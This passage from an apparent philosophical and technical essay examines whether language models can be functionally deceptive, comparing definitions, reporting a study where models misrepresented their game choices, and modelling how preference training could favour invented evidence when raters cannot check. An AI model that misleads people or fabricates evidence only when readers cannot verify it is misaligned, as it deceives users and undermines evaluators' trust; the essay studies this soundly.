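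In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) also call their account functional and cite Krstić for it, but their conditions resemble an older definition by the animal researcher Robert Mitchell. In practice, they count an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and if a trusting, rational recipient who acted on it would help the model follow its instructions.

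The researchers tested 18 models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, on simple two-player games. In Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a model chose A or B and then wrote a message to its opponent, who had yet to choose. The instructions did not ask it to deceive. The researchers counted a message as a misrepresentation if it announced the choice the model had not made. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every outcome was worth zero points. Eleven also did so more often when the opponent had yet to choose than when the opponent had already chosen and the message could have no effect. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of changing the points remained significant in four models.

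These results suggest that some models misrepresent their choices more when it could help them win. The study did not measure whether any opponent believed the messages, which Artiga and Paternotte would require for actual deception. It also leaves open why the models behave this way. Training may have favoured misleading messages because they worked, or the models may have picked up bluffing from human writing about games. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about intentions. They suspect that training details matter more than model size, but describe their evidence on this as correlational.

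The survey *AI Deception* by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gives a more formal definition. At some time *t*, a signaller sends a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if

- *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, whether direct or indirect, now or later,
- *A* is a rational response to *X*, under some model of limited rationality, and
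- *X* is out of line with the signaller's own belief, though *X* may be true.

Someone who tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth could therefore deceive a listener who ends up with a true belief. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's own summary, which describes deception as inducing false beliefs. The definition doesn't mention intention, but it does refer to the signaller's belief, so a judge would still need to find out what the model believes. The benefit clause is also very easy to meet, because it allows any potential, indirect gain. Chen and colleagues say they ground deception in the causal effects of signals, and they don't require a history of selection either.

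### One answer with two histories

In an invented example, a user asks a released model whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. The model says it does and cites a trial with 4,200 patients. The supplement has no effect, and the trial never took place. The user believes the answer, nobody scores the conversation, and the developer never wanted answers like this.

The same answer could have arisen in two ways. Preference training may have made invented trials more common because they convinced raters that wrong answers were right. Or perhaps the model is repeating a false report from a web page in its pretraining text, and later training never favoured such claims for misleading anyone. The table shows whether the answer deceives the user under each definition, assuming for now that training can give outputs functions.

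| Definition | Training favoured invented trials because they misled raters | The model repeats an error from a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | No: the user's response does not benefit the model | No, for the same reason |
| Artiga and Paternotte, *Deception* | Yes | No |
| Artiga and Paternotte, *Deception as Mimicry* | Yes: the answer copies an honest report of a trial | No |
| Krstić | Yes | No |
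| Kenton and colleagues, with reward as the benefit | No: the user's response earns no reward | No, for the same reason |
| Taylor and Bergen | No: a false answer does not help the model do what the user asked | No, for the same reason |
| Chen and colleagues | Unclear: it depends on possible later gains and on what the model believes | No, if the model believes the report |

Only the definitions based on function make the verdict depend on why the model tends to give such answers. Under those based on benefit, the verdict depends on the situation in which the model gives them. Suppose the reader had been a rater during training who believed the answer and scored it highly. The model would then have benefited, so the answer would be deceptive under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But the web-page error would also be deceptive under that definition if a rater believed it and scored it highly.

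Some researchers want to separate deception from error for a practical reason. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all, but these researchers hope developers can prevent deception by changing what benefits the model. That remedy suits a tendency that exists because misleading people benefited the model. It makes less sense for an error that happened to receive a good score once. The history of the tendency therefore matters to the distinction. Definitions based on effects leave out this history, though researchers can apply them without training records.

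### A working definition

A definition suited to language models can keep the function requirement from Artiga and Paternotte and drop the requirement of copying:

> An output disposition is functionally deceptive if and only if it has the etiological function of causing false states in receivers. An output deceives a receiver if it comes from such a disposition and, in carrying out that function, causes a false state in the receiver.

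Causing a false state includes maintaining a false belief or making someone more confident in one. A true statement can do this by suggesting something false. Leaving someone ignorant is not enough. The definition does not require that the model benefits, that the receiver loses, or that anyone intended the outcome. The function has to come from a process such as selection or learning. If a developer deliberately asks for misleading answers, a judge can also report that as a separate finding with its own evidence.

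Functions come from history, so under the working definition a new behavior can't be deceptive when it first appears, which some people will dislike. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter's account would count this as deception immediately, because he defines deception partly by how a signal's use departs from the normal one. Artiga and Paternotte compare it to a collective error, because the new use hasn't spread because of its effects. Likewise, the first invented trial that fooled a rater in training was not yet deceptive, however convincing it was. Invented trials could become deceptive only once training had made them more common because earlier ones had fooled raters.

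## Learning as a source of functions

The working definition applies to a language model only if training can give an output disposition a function. Natural selection, the standard source of functions, works on populations whose members leave offspring, but a model in training is a single network whose weights keep changing. The nearest precedent in nature is an animal that learns, such as a rat that starts pressing a lever for food. The rat acquires this habit within its lifetime, with no change to its genes. If learning can give the habit a function, reinforcement learning might do the same for a model's dispositions. Otherwise, a model's only functions may be those its developers intended.

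### How conditioning recruits an internal state

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that conditioning creates functions. He was writing about belief rather than deception, and wanted to show how a belief's meaning could help explain what an animal does, even if nerves and muscles account for every movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out his argument using the example of a rat in a box where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on.

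1. When the light comes on, the rat's brain goes into some state, C. Because C goes with the light, it *indicates* the light, much as a wide tree ring indicates a good year for the tree. At first, C does not make the rat press anything.
2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
3. Over many trials, C begins to cause the pressing movement, M.
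4. C gains this control because it indicates the light. If the food had not depended on the light, no indicator of the light would have ended up connected to M.
5. C now has the function of indicating the light.

In Dretske's terms, conditioning has recruited C as a cause of M. He holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that a representation that causes movement in this way is a belief, or at least a primitive one.

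The light triggered each press, but it doesn't explain why C leads to pressing rather than to scratching the floor. The rat's training explains that. Dretske calls the training a structuring cause, and etiological functions come from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich give the example of a house where a thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. The heat triggers the door, but someone must have had a reason for connecting a thermostat to it. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer mouse, whose movement triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, a prompt triggers a language model's answer, and training explains why that prompt leads to that kind of answer.

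Lockery and Stich also compared Dretske's argument with the neuroscience of the time. Researchers had long known of brain states that vary with what an animal senses, and of sites where artificial stimulation produces blinks or twitches. They knew much less about how operant conditioning (learning from the results of one's own actions) connects the two. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's sketch fits simple learning quite well but is a poor model of human belief. That limitation matters little here, because an output disposition is more like a trained habit than a human belief.

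### A bird that learns to avoid a butterfly

Dretske also discussed birds that eat butterflies, an example Stich (1990) examines closely in *Building Belief*. A bird eats a monarch, finds it disgusting and soon leaves monarchs alone. C is the state that the sight of a monarch produces in the bird, M is turning away, and the reward is avoiding the disgusting taste. C comes to control turning away because it indicates monarchs, so it acquires the function of indicating them.

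Now a harmless butterfly with nearly identical wings moves into the area. The bird sees it, goes into C and turns away. There is no monarch, so C has failed to do what it is for, and the bird has misrepresented what it saw. (Dretske and Stich used the viceroy, which is not really harmless, so the lookalike here is an imaginary one.)

Learning alone can therefore put a receiver into a false state, but nothing in the example has a learned function of deceiving. If the lookalike's wings are deceptive, it is because natural selection favoured butterflies that birds mistook for monarchs. A deceptive function can come from learning only if the deceiver itself learns from the rewards of misleading someone.

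### Retention without reproduction

Stich complains that Dretske never defined "function" and relied on readers' intuitions. Two later theories explain more explicitly how learning can create functions.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Justin Garson's theory broadens the notion of selection to include differential retention, in which some items last longer than others without leaving copies. His main example is the developing brain, which forms more connections than it keeps. Activity helps determine which ones survive. On this theory, a surviving connection has a function if it outlasted others because of what it did.

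This account may attribute functions to too many things. Waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so the hard rocks on a beach are there because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness is *for* surviving waves. Garson replies that items with functions must belong to a population in which one member's success affects the others' chances of success. Connections in a brain compete with each other, but a rock doesn't last longer when its neighbour crumbles. This restriction excludes the rocks, though one could fairly ask whether there is any other reason to adopt it.

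Nicholas Shea's theory also allows a system to have functions without having offspring. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the three processes that Shea thinks can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of the individual, and learning from feedback. A stabilised function is an outcome that a system tends to produce because of one of these processes. For instance, frogs snap at small black things that fly past. The habit persists because those things have usually been food, not because they are small and black. Catching food is therefore the stabilised outcome, and a frog that catches an inedible pellet has failed.

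Williams applies this to language models. Pretraining stabilises a tendency to produce probable text, and it does not discourage a false continuation when that is the most likely one. In RLHF, however, developers may ask raters how helpful, honest and harmless an answer is. Williams argues that models trained this way can acquire the task of giving appropriate and truthful answers, because the meaning of their earlier answers affected the feedback.

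That argument is more convincing where raters can tell true answers from false ones. Otherwise, they approve answers that seem true, and their feedback can stabilise whatever makes falsehoods believable. So on Shea's theory, a model could have the function of telling the truth on some subjects and of misleading people on others.

### Whether learning copies anything

Some philosophers think functions require copying, and they doubt that learning involves enough of it. They mainly criticize David Papineau's proposal that learned beliefs have functions because learning is a process of selection. They judge this proposal by a general definition of selection from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. On that definition, selection requires repeated cycles of copying and variation, in which some items are copied more than others because of how they interact with their surroundings.

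Conditioning seems to fit. A pigeon in a box tries many movements, and the one that releases food, pecking a button, becomes more frequent. It is less clear that one peck is a copy of another, because yesterday's peck did not directly produce today's. Both came from some lasting state of the pigeon's brain. But a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of something with a function. A definition of copying loose enough to include hearts may therefore include pecks too.

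Beliefs are harder to fit into the definition. Someone who reads in an atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia may never have considered any other city, in which case the belief was not selected over alternatives. Even when a person tests several hypotheses and keeps one, that hypothesis survives but doesn't multiply.

Papineau could say instead that selection acts on concepts and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts in them. The critics reply that a combination doesn't get a function just because its parts have functions. If a hinge and a blade from two broken tools fall together in a drawer and happen to cut string, the combination has no function, even though each part has one.

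Ruth Millikan argues that beliefs can also have derived proper functions, which they get from the mechanisms that form them. Those mechanisms got their own functions from natural selection. If this applied to language models, an answer would get its function from whatever produced it. A developer who built a training process to yield useful answers might then have given even the invented statistics the function of being useful.

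The objection is much stronger against beliefs than against trained habits, and its proponents accept that operant conditioning may well be a selection process. Reinforcement learning resembles the pigeon's training, with varied outputs in place of movements and scores in place of food. Pretraining is more like reading the atlas, because the text supplies the correct next token regardless of what the model would have written. So if functions require selection with copying, preference training is a better candidate than pretraining for giving a model functions.

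Suppose training rewarded citing figures and, separately, sounding confident, in both cases because the answers were good. A later answer might combine the two into a convincing falsehood. That answer would not have the function of deceiving just because citing figures and sounding confident each had some function.

### When the learning period ends

Dretske's account has a further problem with timing. On his strict definition of indication, C indicates monarchs only if, in the bird's surroundings, C never occurs without one. This must hold while the bird is learning, so the bird can make errors only after learning or in different surroundings. If lookalikes were common during learning, C indicated "a monarch or a lookalike", and turning away from a lookalike was never an error. But the bird keeps learning from what it eats, and there is no clear point at which learning ends and errors become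 possible.

Stich finds a similar gap across locations. He imagines a species of bird that lives across a state, with many monarch lookalikes at one end and none at the other. Somewhere between the two ends, C stops indicating "monarch or lookalike" and starts indicating "monarch", but he sees no principled way to say where.

Dretske tried to solve a related difficulty by appealing to continued learning. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. Whether the bacteria have then misrepresented anything depends on whether the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen or only the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske answered that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing definitely represents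 that thing, because no fixed list of nearer cues could replace it. Barry Loewer pointed out that the creature's conditioning ends when it dies, which completes the list of cues.

Godfrey-Smith argues in *Indication and adaptation* (1992) that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, but in ways that suggest a better theory. One improvement is to drop the strict definition and ask which encounters strengthened the bird's habit. Only encounters with foul-tasting butterflies did, and eating a lookalike would, if anything, have weakened it. So C has the function of indicating foul-tasting butterflies at both ends of Stich's state. The bird's learning doesn't have to stop before C can have this function, just as hearts have functions even though natural selection continues.

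This reply does not remove every ambiguity. In one of Stich's versions of the rat's box, a switch turns on the light and also makes the lever work. On every rewarded trial, the light was on, the switch was closed and pressing the lever would bring food, so C indicated each of these. The last is the best candidate for what led to the reward, but that doesn't determine whether C is about food in general or the particular brand of pellet.

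The timing is clearer for a released language model, because its learning ended with the last update to its weights. Training a later version is a new period of learning with its own end. But a clear end does not show what training favoured, and it makes Loewer's point apply sooner, because the cues the model can use to detect anything are fixed once its weights are fixed.

### The drongo's false alarms

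The fork-tailed drongo, a black African bird, is a deceiver that may itself learn. Drongos follow meerkats and other foraging animals and give alarm calls when they see a predator. Sometimes, when one of these animals has found food, a drongo gives a false alarm and takes the food as the animal flees. Tom Flower and his colleagues studied wild drongos in the Kalahari and found that the birds use other species' alarm calls as well as their own, and that they tend to switch to a different call when the last one has failed to fool a victim.

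If a drongo learned this habit by conditioning, C would be a state that indicates an animal with food, and M would be the alarm call. The drongo gets the food because the other animal wrongly reacts as though a predator were near. Conditioning could then give C the function of indicating an animal with food, which involves no falsehood. It could also give the tendency to call in that situation the function of making animals flee from a predator that isn't there, which would make the tendency functionally deceptive.

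Switching calls after a failure suggests that feedback affects what a drongo does next. It doesn't prove that the whole habit is learned, because natural selection could have produced a general rule of trying another call when one fails. Studying drongos raised without any chance to steal would help separate the two explanations. If they began to give false alarms regularly only after some early ones had won them food, that would be good evidence that the alarms acquired their function through learning.

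### An indicator that the reader cannot check

Training might recruit an internal state in a language model in much the same way. C would be a pattern of activity that occurs when the reader cannot check an answer, M would be inventing evidence, and the reward would be a high score.

Recruitment requires a contrast, as it did for the rat. In a hypothetical example, half of the raters can check sources and half can't. Fabricated evidence scores 0.8 with raters who can't check and 0.2 with those who can, while honestly admitting uncertainty scores 0.5 with both groups.

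| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always admits uncertainty | 0.50 |
| Always invents evidence | 0.50 |
| Invents evidence only when the rater can't check | 0.65 |

Training would favour the third policy, which the model can follow only if something inside it distinguishes the two kinds of rater. If no rater could ever check, inventing evidence would score 0.8 every time, and nothing in training would favour connecting it to an indicator. Wen and colleagues' experiment was closer to this case, because their evaluators all worked under the same time limit. A disposition to invent evidence could still be functionally deceptive without an indicator, but it would not depend on who was reading.

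A model could use an internal state that indicates whether readers can check its claims to add warnings for those who cannot, so finding such a state would not be enough to show deception. Only the connection between that state and invented evidence could have a deceptive function, and only if training strengthened that connection because the evidence had misled raters.

Stich's problem would also arise again. In training, the readers who couldn't check might also have been the ones with long passages or technical questions, so C might indicate either of those instead. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by giving the model a long, technical passage and a reader with a search tool.

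They could test whether C causes the invention by changing C directly and leaving the prompt alone. Williams describes an experiment of this kind by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who took the change in a network's activity that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the network was processing other countries. With China, this produced "Beijing". The change had no effect in 37% of cases, so a failed attempt with C would be only weak evidence that C doesn't cause the invention.

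A successful attempt would show that C causes the model to invent evidence, but not how the connection arose. To find that out, researchers could apply the same change to versions of the model from before and after preference training. They could also repeat the training with scores that don't depend on whether the rater could check. If training recruited C because of what it indicates, the connection should not form in the repeated run.

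## Comparing model training with natural selection

Natural selection and preference training follow nearly the same equation. In natural selection, a variant spreads if it leaves more offspring than the others in its population. In preference training, a kind of answer becomes more probable if it scores better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Pretraining follows a different equation, which has no term for how an answer affects its readers.

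We can't tell from the equations alone whether training gives a model's dispositions functions, because almost any change can be written mathematically as selection. The answer depends on where the scores come from and on several ways training differs from evolution.

### The policy gradient and the replicator equation

Suppose a model can give only *n* answers to a prompt. It has one adjustable number, called a logit and written θᵢ, for each answer *i*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

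pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θₙ))

Raising one logit makes that answer more probable and all the others less so. Researchers call the resulting set of probabilities a policy. If answer *i* earns the reward rᵢ, the policy's mean reward is

R = p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ

To increase R, the training software needs to know how R changes with each logit. A small increase in θᵢ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other probability pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each of these rates by the reward for that answer and adding them up gives

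∂R/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

This is the policy gradient. Training changes each logit in proportion to it, so an answer's logit rises if its reward is above the mean and falls if it is below.

Biologists use the replicator equation for a population in which variant *i* has the share pᵢ and the fitness rᵢ:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

The right-hand sides are identical, but the left-hand sides are not. The replicator equation gives the change in a variant's share, while the policy gradient gives the change in a logit. Converting the logits back into probabilities brings in the shares a second time:

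dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ[pᵢ(rᵢ − R) − Σⱼ pⱼ²(rⱼ − R)]

During training, a rare answer with a high reward becomes common more slowly than an equally rare and equally successful variant would in a population under natural selection.

The natural policy gradient removes the difference by measuring the size of a training step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each probability changes with each logit. The ordinary gradient is J multiplied by the list of rewards, *r*. For a softmax policy, J is also the matrix that measures distances between nearby sets of probabilities. The natural gradient divides by that matrix, which cancels J and leaves *r*, so each logit rises in proportion to its reward. (J has no strict inverse, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, but for the same reason this doesn't affect the result.)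 The probabilities then change at the rate J*r*, which is pᵢ(rᵢ − R), exactly as in the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) presents an algorithm that uses this relationship.

A real model has far too many possible answers to list, so the software estimates the gradient from a sample. It does this with the log-derivative trick, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) counts among the field's basic tools. The gradient of R equals the average, over answers the model actually gives, of the reward multiplied by the gradient of log pᵢ. The software therefore needs a score for each sampled answer, but not the reason for it. The formula gives the same weight to an answer that earned 0.9 by being right and one that earned 0.9 by fooling the rater.

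Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers to one prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026). *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that if every answer earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the group produces no change in the model. Natural selection likewise has nothing to act on when all variants are equally fit.

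*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO as "pure selection" when the rewards contain no errors. In its equations, plain GRPO multiplies the rewards by J twice, as the ordinary gradient does. With an added penalty for large changes in the probabilities at each step, GRPO multiplies the rewards by J only once, which gives the replicator equation.

Sampling adds chance to training, as it does to natural selection in small populations. An answer with a probability of 0.2 will be missing from about 41% of groups of four sampled answers, and then it gets no reward. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ordinary and replicator-style methods differ substantially in single sampled updates, though they were designed to be nearly identical on average. The replicator-style method corrects for how likely the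 sampled answer was, which makes its updates noisier.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a medical question: "not sure", a true answer that it has checked, and a convincing falsehood. Raters can't check sources, and they like the falsehood best.

The simplest discrete version of the replicator equation multiplies each answer's share by its reward and divides the result by the mean reward. The mean reward at the start is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.59. The falsehood's share therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.59, or about 0.31.

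| Answer | Reward | Share at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Checked true answer | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Convincing falsehood | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The true answer becomes more common at first because its reward is above the mean. After two rounds, the falsehood has raised the mean to 0.72, and the true answer starts to become less common even though its reward hasn't changed. Someone who looked only at the first round might conclude that training was making the model more truthful.

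The exact figures depend on the version of the equation. The standard discrete form in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* multiplies each share by the exponential of the reward, and the falsehood's share then reaches 0.27 after one round.

The ordinary policy gradient makes a bigger difference. Under the replicator equation, the falsehood's share initially grows at a rate of 0.062 and the true answer's at 0.033. Under the ordinary gradient, both shares initially grow at about 0.017, because the true answer's larger share makes up for its smaller advantage.

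With enough training, the falsehood still comes to dominate the model's outputs. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed this gradient for a model that mixes several fixed policies and proved that continued training drives the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward towards zero.

They also found an effect that the replicator equation lacks. If two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing relative to the other, whereas the replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged. So if two falsehoods convince raters equally well, training can make one much more common than the other just because the model already gave it more often. The falsehoods' effect on raters may explain why the model gives either one so often, but it doesn't explain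 the gap between them.

### The pretraining update

In pretraining, the software compares the model's probabilities with a token that is already there in the text. If the next token is *y*, the loss is −log p_y, which is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Differentiating with the same softmax formula gives

∂L/∂θᵢ = pᵢ − (1 if *i* is the observed token, otherwise 0)

The gradient of the loss for each logit is the token's predicted probability minus its observed value, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. The software moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the observed token's logit rises, all the others fall, and the observed token becomes more probable.

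In an invented example, a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Before the last word, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. The gradients are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1, so the update raises Sydney's logit and lowers the other two. The update would be the same whether the author was lying, joking or mistaken, and however many people read or believed the sentence. Williams thinks that "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If so, pretraining could also favour the wrong city over many texts.

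This does not involve the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same update on examples that the developer has chosen. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also contrasts fine-tuning, which imitates a fixed demonstration, with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own output and makes successful outputs more probable. A developer may choose examples because they persuaded people, but the update does not depend on why the examples were chosen.

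Averaged over many texts, the change in a token's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is how often the token occurs in that context. Learning stops when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. With a little algebra, this change becomes

qᵢ − pᵢ = pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)

This again has the form of the policy gradient, with a "reward" of qᵢ/pᵢ and a mean reward of 1. Pretraining therefore looks like selection too if any number can count as fitness, but this one measures only how far the model underestimates a token's frequency.

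### The Price equation

Biologists have a still more general way to describe selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to machine learning. The Price equation gives the change in the average value of a trait *z* over one round, where *w* is relative fitness:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first term is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and measures the change from variants becoming more or less common. The second measures the change from variants themselves changing. In the invented medical example, *z* is 1 for the falsehood and 0 for the other answers. The covariance is 0.105, which accounts for the falsehood's whole rise from 0.20 to 0.305. The second term is zero because the answers don't change.

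From this equation, Frank derives a law for any set of adjustable numbers θ:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here *f* is the force towards better performance, usually a gradient. M rescales it, *b* covers other steady influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, M measures how much the traits vary and how closely they vary together. As the population narrows around a single point, the statistics in *f* become ordinary gradients, and the same law describes one network whose weights change over time. Frank shows that natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and Adam (a common method for training neural networks) are special cases of this law.

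This result shows that selection and gradient descent have something in common, but it doesn't show that gradient descent gives anything a function. Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis, and that the Price equation is just notation for dividing a change into parts. Because this notation fits every learning process, we can't use it to distinguish the processes that create functions from those that don't.

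The covariance also cannot identify what the raters responded to. If the true answer and the falsehood in the example both cite a figure, the covariance between fitness and citing a figure is 0.16, which is higher than the covariance between fitness and being the falsehood. The raters may have liked figures, the false conclusion, or something else that both answers had.

To claim that training gave a disposition a deceptive function, one has to look at how each reward came about. In preference training, a person reads an answer and judges it, or a reward model predicts that judgment, so a false belief could cause the reward.

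### Directed change

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas training moves a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial difference between the two processes. According to teleosemantic theories, what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produced it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model can meet this requirement because a setting of its weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. In their view, the two processes are still alike in the respect that matters, since each has a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

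That reply doesn't establish an etiological function, which requires that a trait exist because of its effects, not just that the process that produced it had a goal. An engineer who calculates that a wing will lift a plane has a goal, but the first wing exists because of the calculation, not because of what earlier wings did.

A better reply is that the direction of training comes from the past effects of the model's answers. In preference training, the model gave answers, those answers earned scores, and the software made the high-scoring ones more probable. This is closer to Lamarck's account of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired, than to Darwin's. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a similar description of human culture, in which knowledge passes directly to later generations. A cultural practice can still persist because of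 what it did for earlier people, whether or not it arose at random.

The engineer's case applies to some of what training produces. A gradient estimates what a small change in a weight would do, and the training software changes the weight before the network has ever run with the new value. At first, the new weight is there because of a calculation, and it has a record of past effects only if later updates leave it in place. Directed change is therefore a bigger problem for claims about single weights than for claims about a kind of answer that raters have already scored many times.

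### One network instead of a population

Training changes only one network, but in preference training the possible answers compete, and each answer's probability corresponds to a variant's share of a population. The software also samples many answers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100 million sampled attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning.

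The answers to a prompt also compete in a strict sense, because their probabilities must add up to one and an answer can gain probability only if others lose it. This satisfies the condition that Garson added to his theory of functions by differential retention so that the hardness of rocks on a beach wouldn't count as having a function. The lack of a population of networks therefore doesn't weaken the claim that dispositions competing in this way have functions.

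However, it can change which disposition wins. Brennan and colleagues imagine copies of an AI agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a given generation face the same conditions, and those that choose wrongly leave no copies. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, at 80%. But if every copy does so, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though a copy that chooses at random in those proportions succeeds only 68% of the time.

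This kind of extinction doesn't happen under the policy gradient. The gradient follows the mean reward, so with the same odds it would push the model towards always choosing the task. Biologists' intuitions about which traits will spread can therefore mislead us about training. But whichever disposition spreads still does so because of the rewards it earned.

### Shared weights

In the derivation of the policy gradient, each answer had its own logit. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits for every answer to every prompt. When the software makes one answer more probable, it also changes the probabilities of other answers, including answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

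The matrix M in Frank's law can represent this. Suppose a model has two habits, citing figures and inventing them, and raters reward only the first. The force on the two habits is then (1, 0). If they depend on many of the same weights, M might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the resulting changes are 1 and 0.8. Inventing figures grows almost as fast as citing them, though no rater ever responded to it. (These numbers are invented too.)

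In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a small model learned two styles of answering. In one, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and in the other it did the reverse. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions alone. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, though the questions were the same apart from their labels and the researchers had not rewarded any refusals.

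Evolution has the same complication, because genes often affect several traits at once. But a network's habits may overlap much more, and nobody has a complete list of them. This difference weakens claims of function more than any other listed here. Even if preference training made a kind of falsehood more common, it may have favoured something else that depends on the same weights.

### Penalties for drifting from an earlier model

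Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The GRPO objective in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the earlier model's. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, this penalty keeps the model close to the language it learned earlier while the reward selects for success.

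If sᵢ is the earlier model's probability for an answer, the penalised objective is highest when

pᵢ is proportional to sᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β)

With β = 0.2 and the starting shares from the medical example, the falsehood settles at 0.57 instead of approaching 1. The true answer settles at 0.31 and "not sure" at 0.12.

Each answer's final share depends on how often the earlier model produced it and how much reward it received. The reward explains why the falsehood is now 2.8 times as common as before. But "not sure" received the lowest reward of the three answers, and remains only because the earlier model produced it so often. A researcher who found it in the finished model would be wrong to infer that raters had liked it.

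The penalty thus weakens any claim of function based only on a disposition's presence after preference training, but not a claim based on an increase caused by the reward.

### Developers' purposes

Unlike natural selection, training is carried out by people with a purpose. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest that developers' many design choices make a language model a product of selection at least as much as other artefacts are. If so, a model's functions might be whatever its developers meant it to do, and a deceptive answer would just be a malfunction.

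*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) has an example that shows why the designers' purposes don't determine what function training gives a model's outputs. SmartCredit is an imaginary neural network that rates mortgage applicants. The bank wants it to measure how likely they are to repay. Its programmers train it on millions of old cases and score it by how closely its ratings match those of the human assessors who handled them. Suppose that those assessors marked people down for living in a certain district, whether or not they repaid their loans. Training would favour the same prejudice in SmartCredit, and the bank's good intentions would not change any of the training updates.

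If a developer wants honest answers but rewards convincing ones, the model may have the function of informing people because the developer built it for that purpose. Some of its dispositions may also have the function of misleading people, because they led to reward by doing so. The first function doesn't cancel the second, but it gives the developer grounds to call the misleading answers a failure of the product.

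### Whether training selects on meaning

Philosophers debate whether a language model's words can refer to anything or have meaning only for the people who read them. Several have answered by looking at how models are trained, and their arguments are also relevant to deception.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the standard for success lies wholly within language. Ultimate functions are what the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that RLHF can give a model such functions, because raters rank answers by explicit norms that usually include truthfulness. A model trained this way has the function of making true statements, and it can often fail by saying false things without losing that function. Similarly, prey animals frequently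 react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator.

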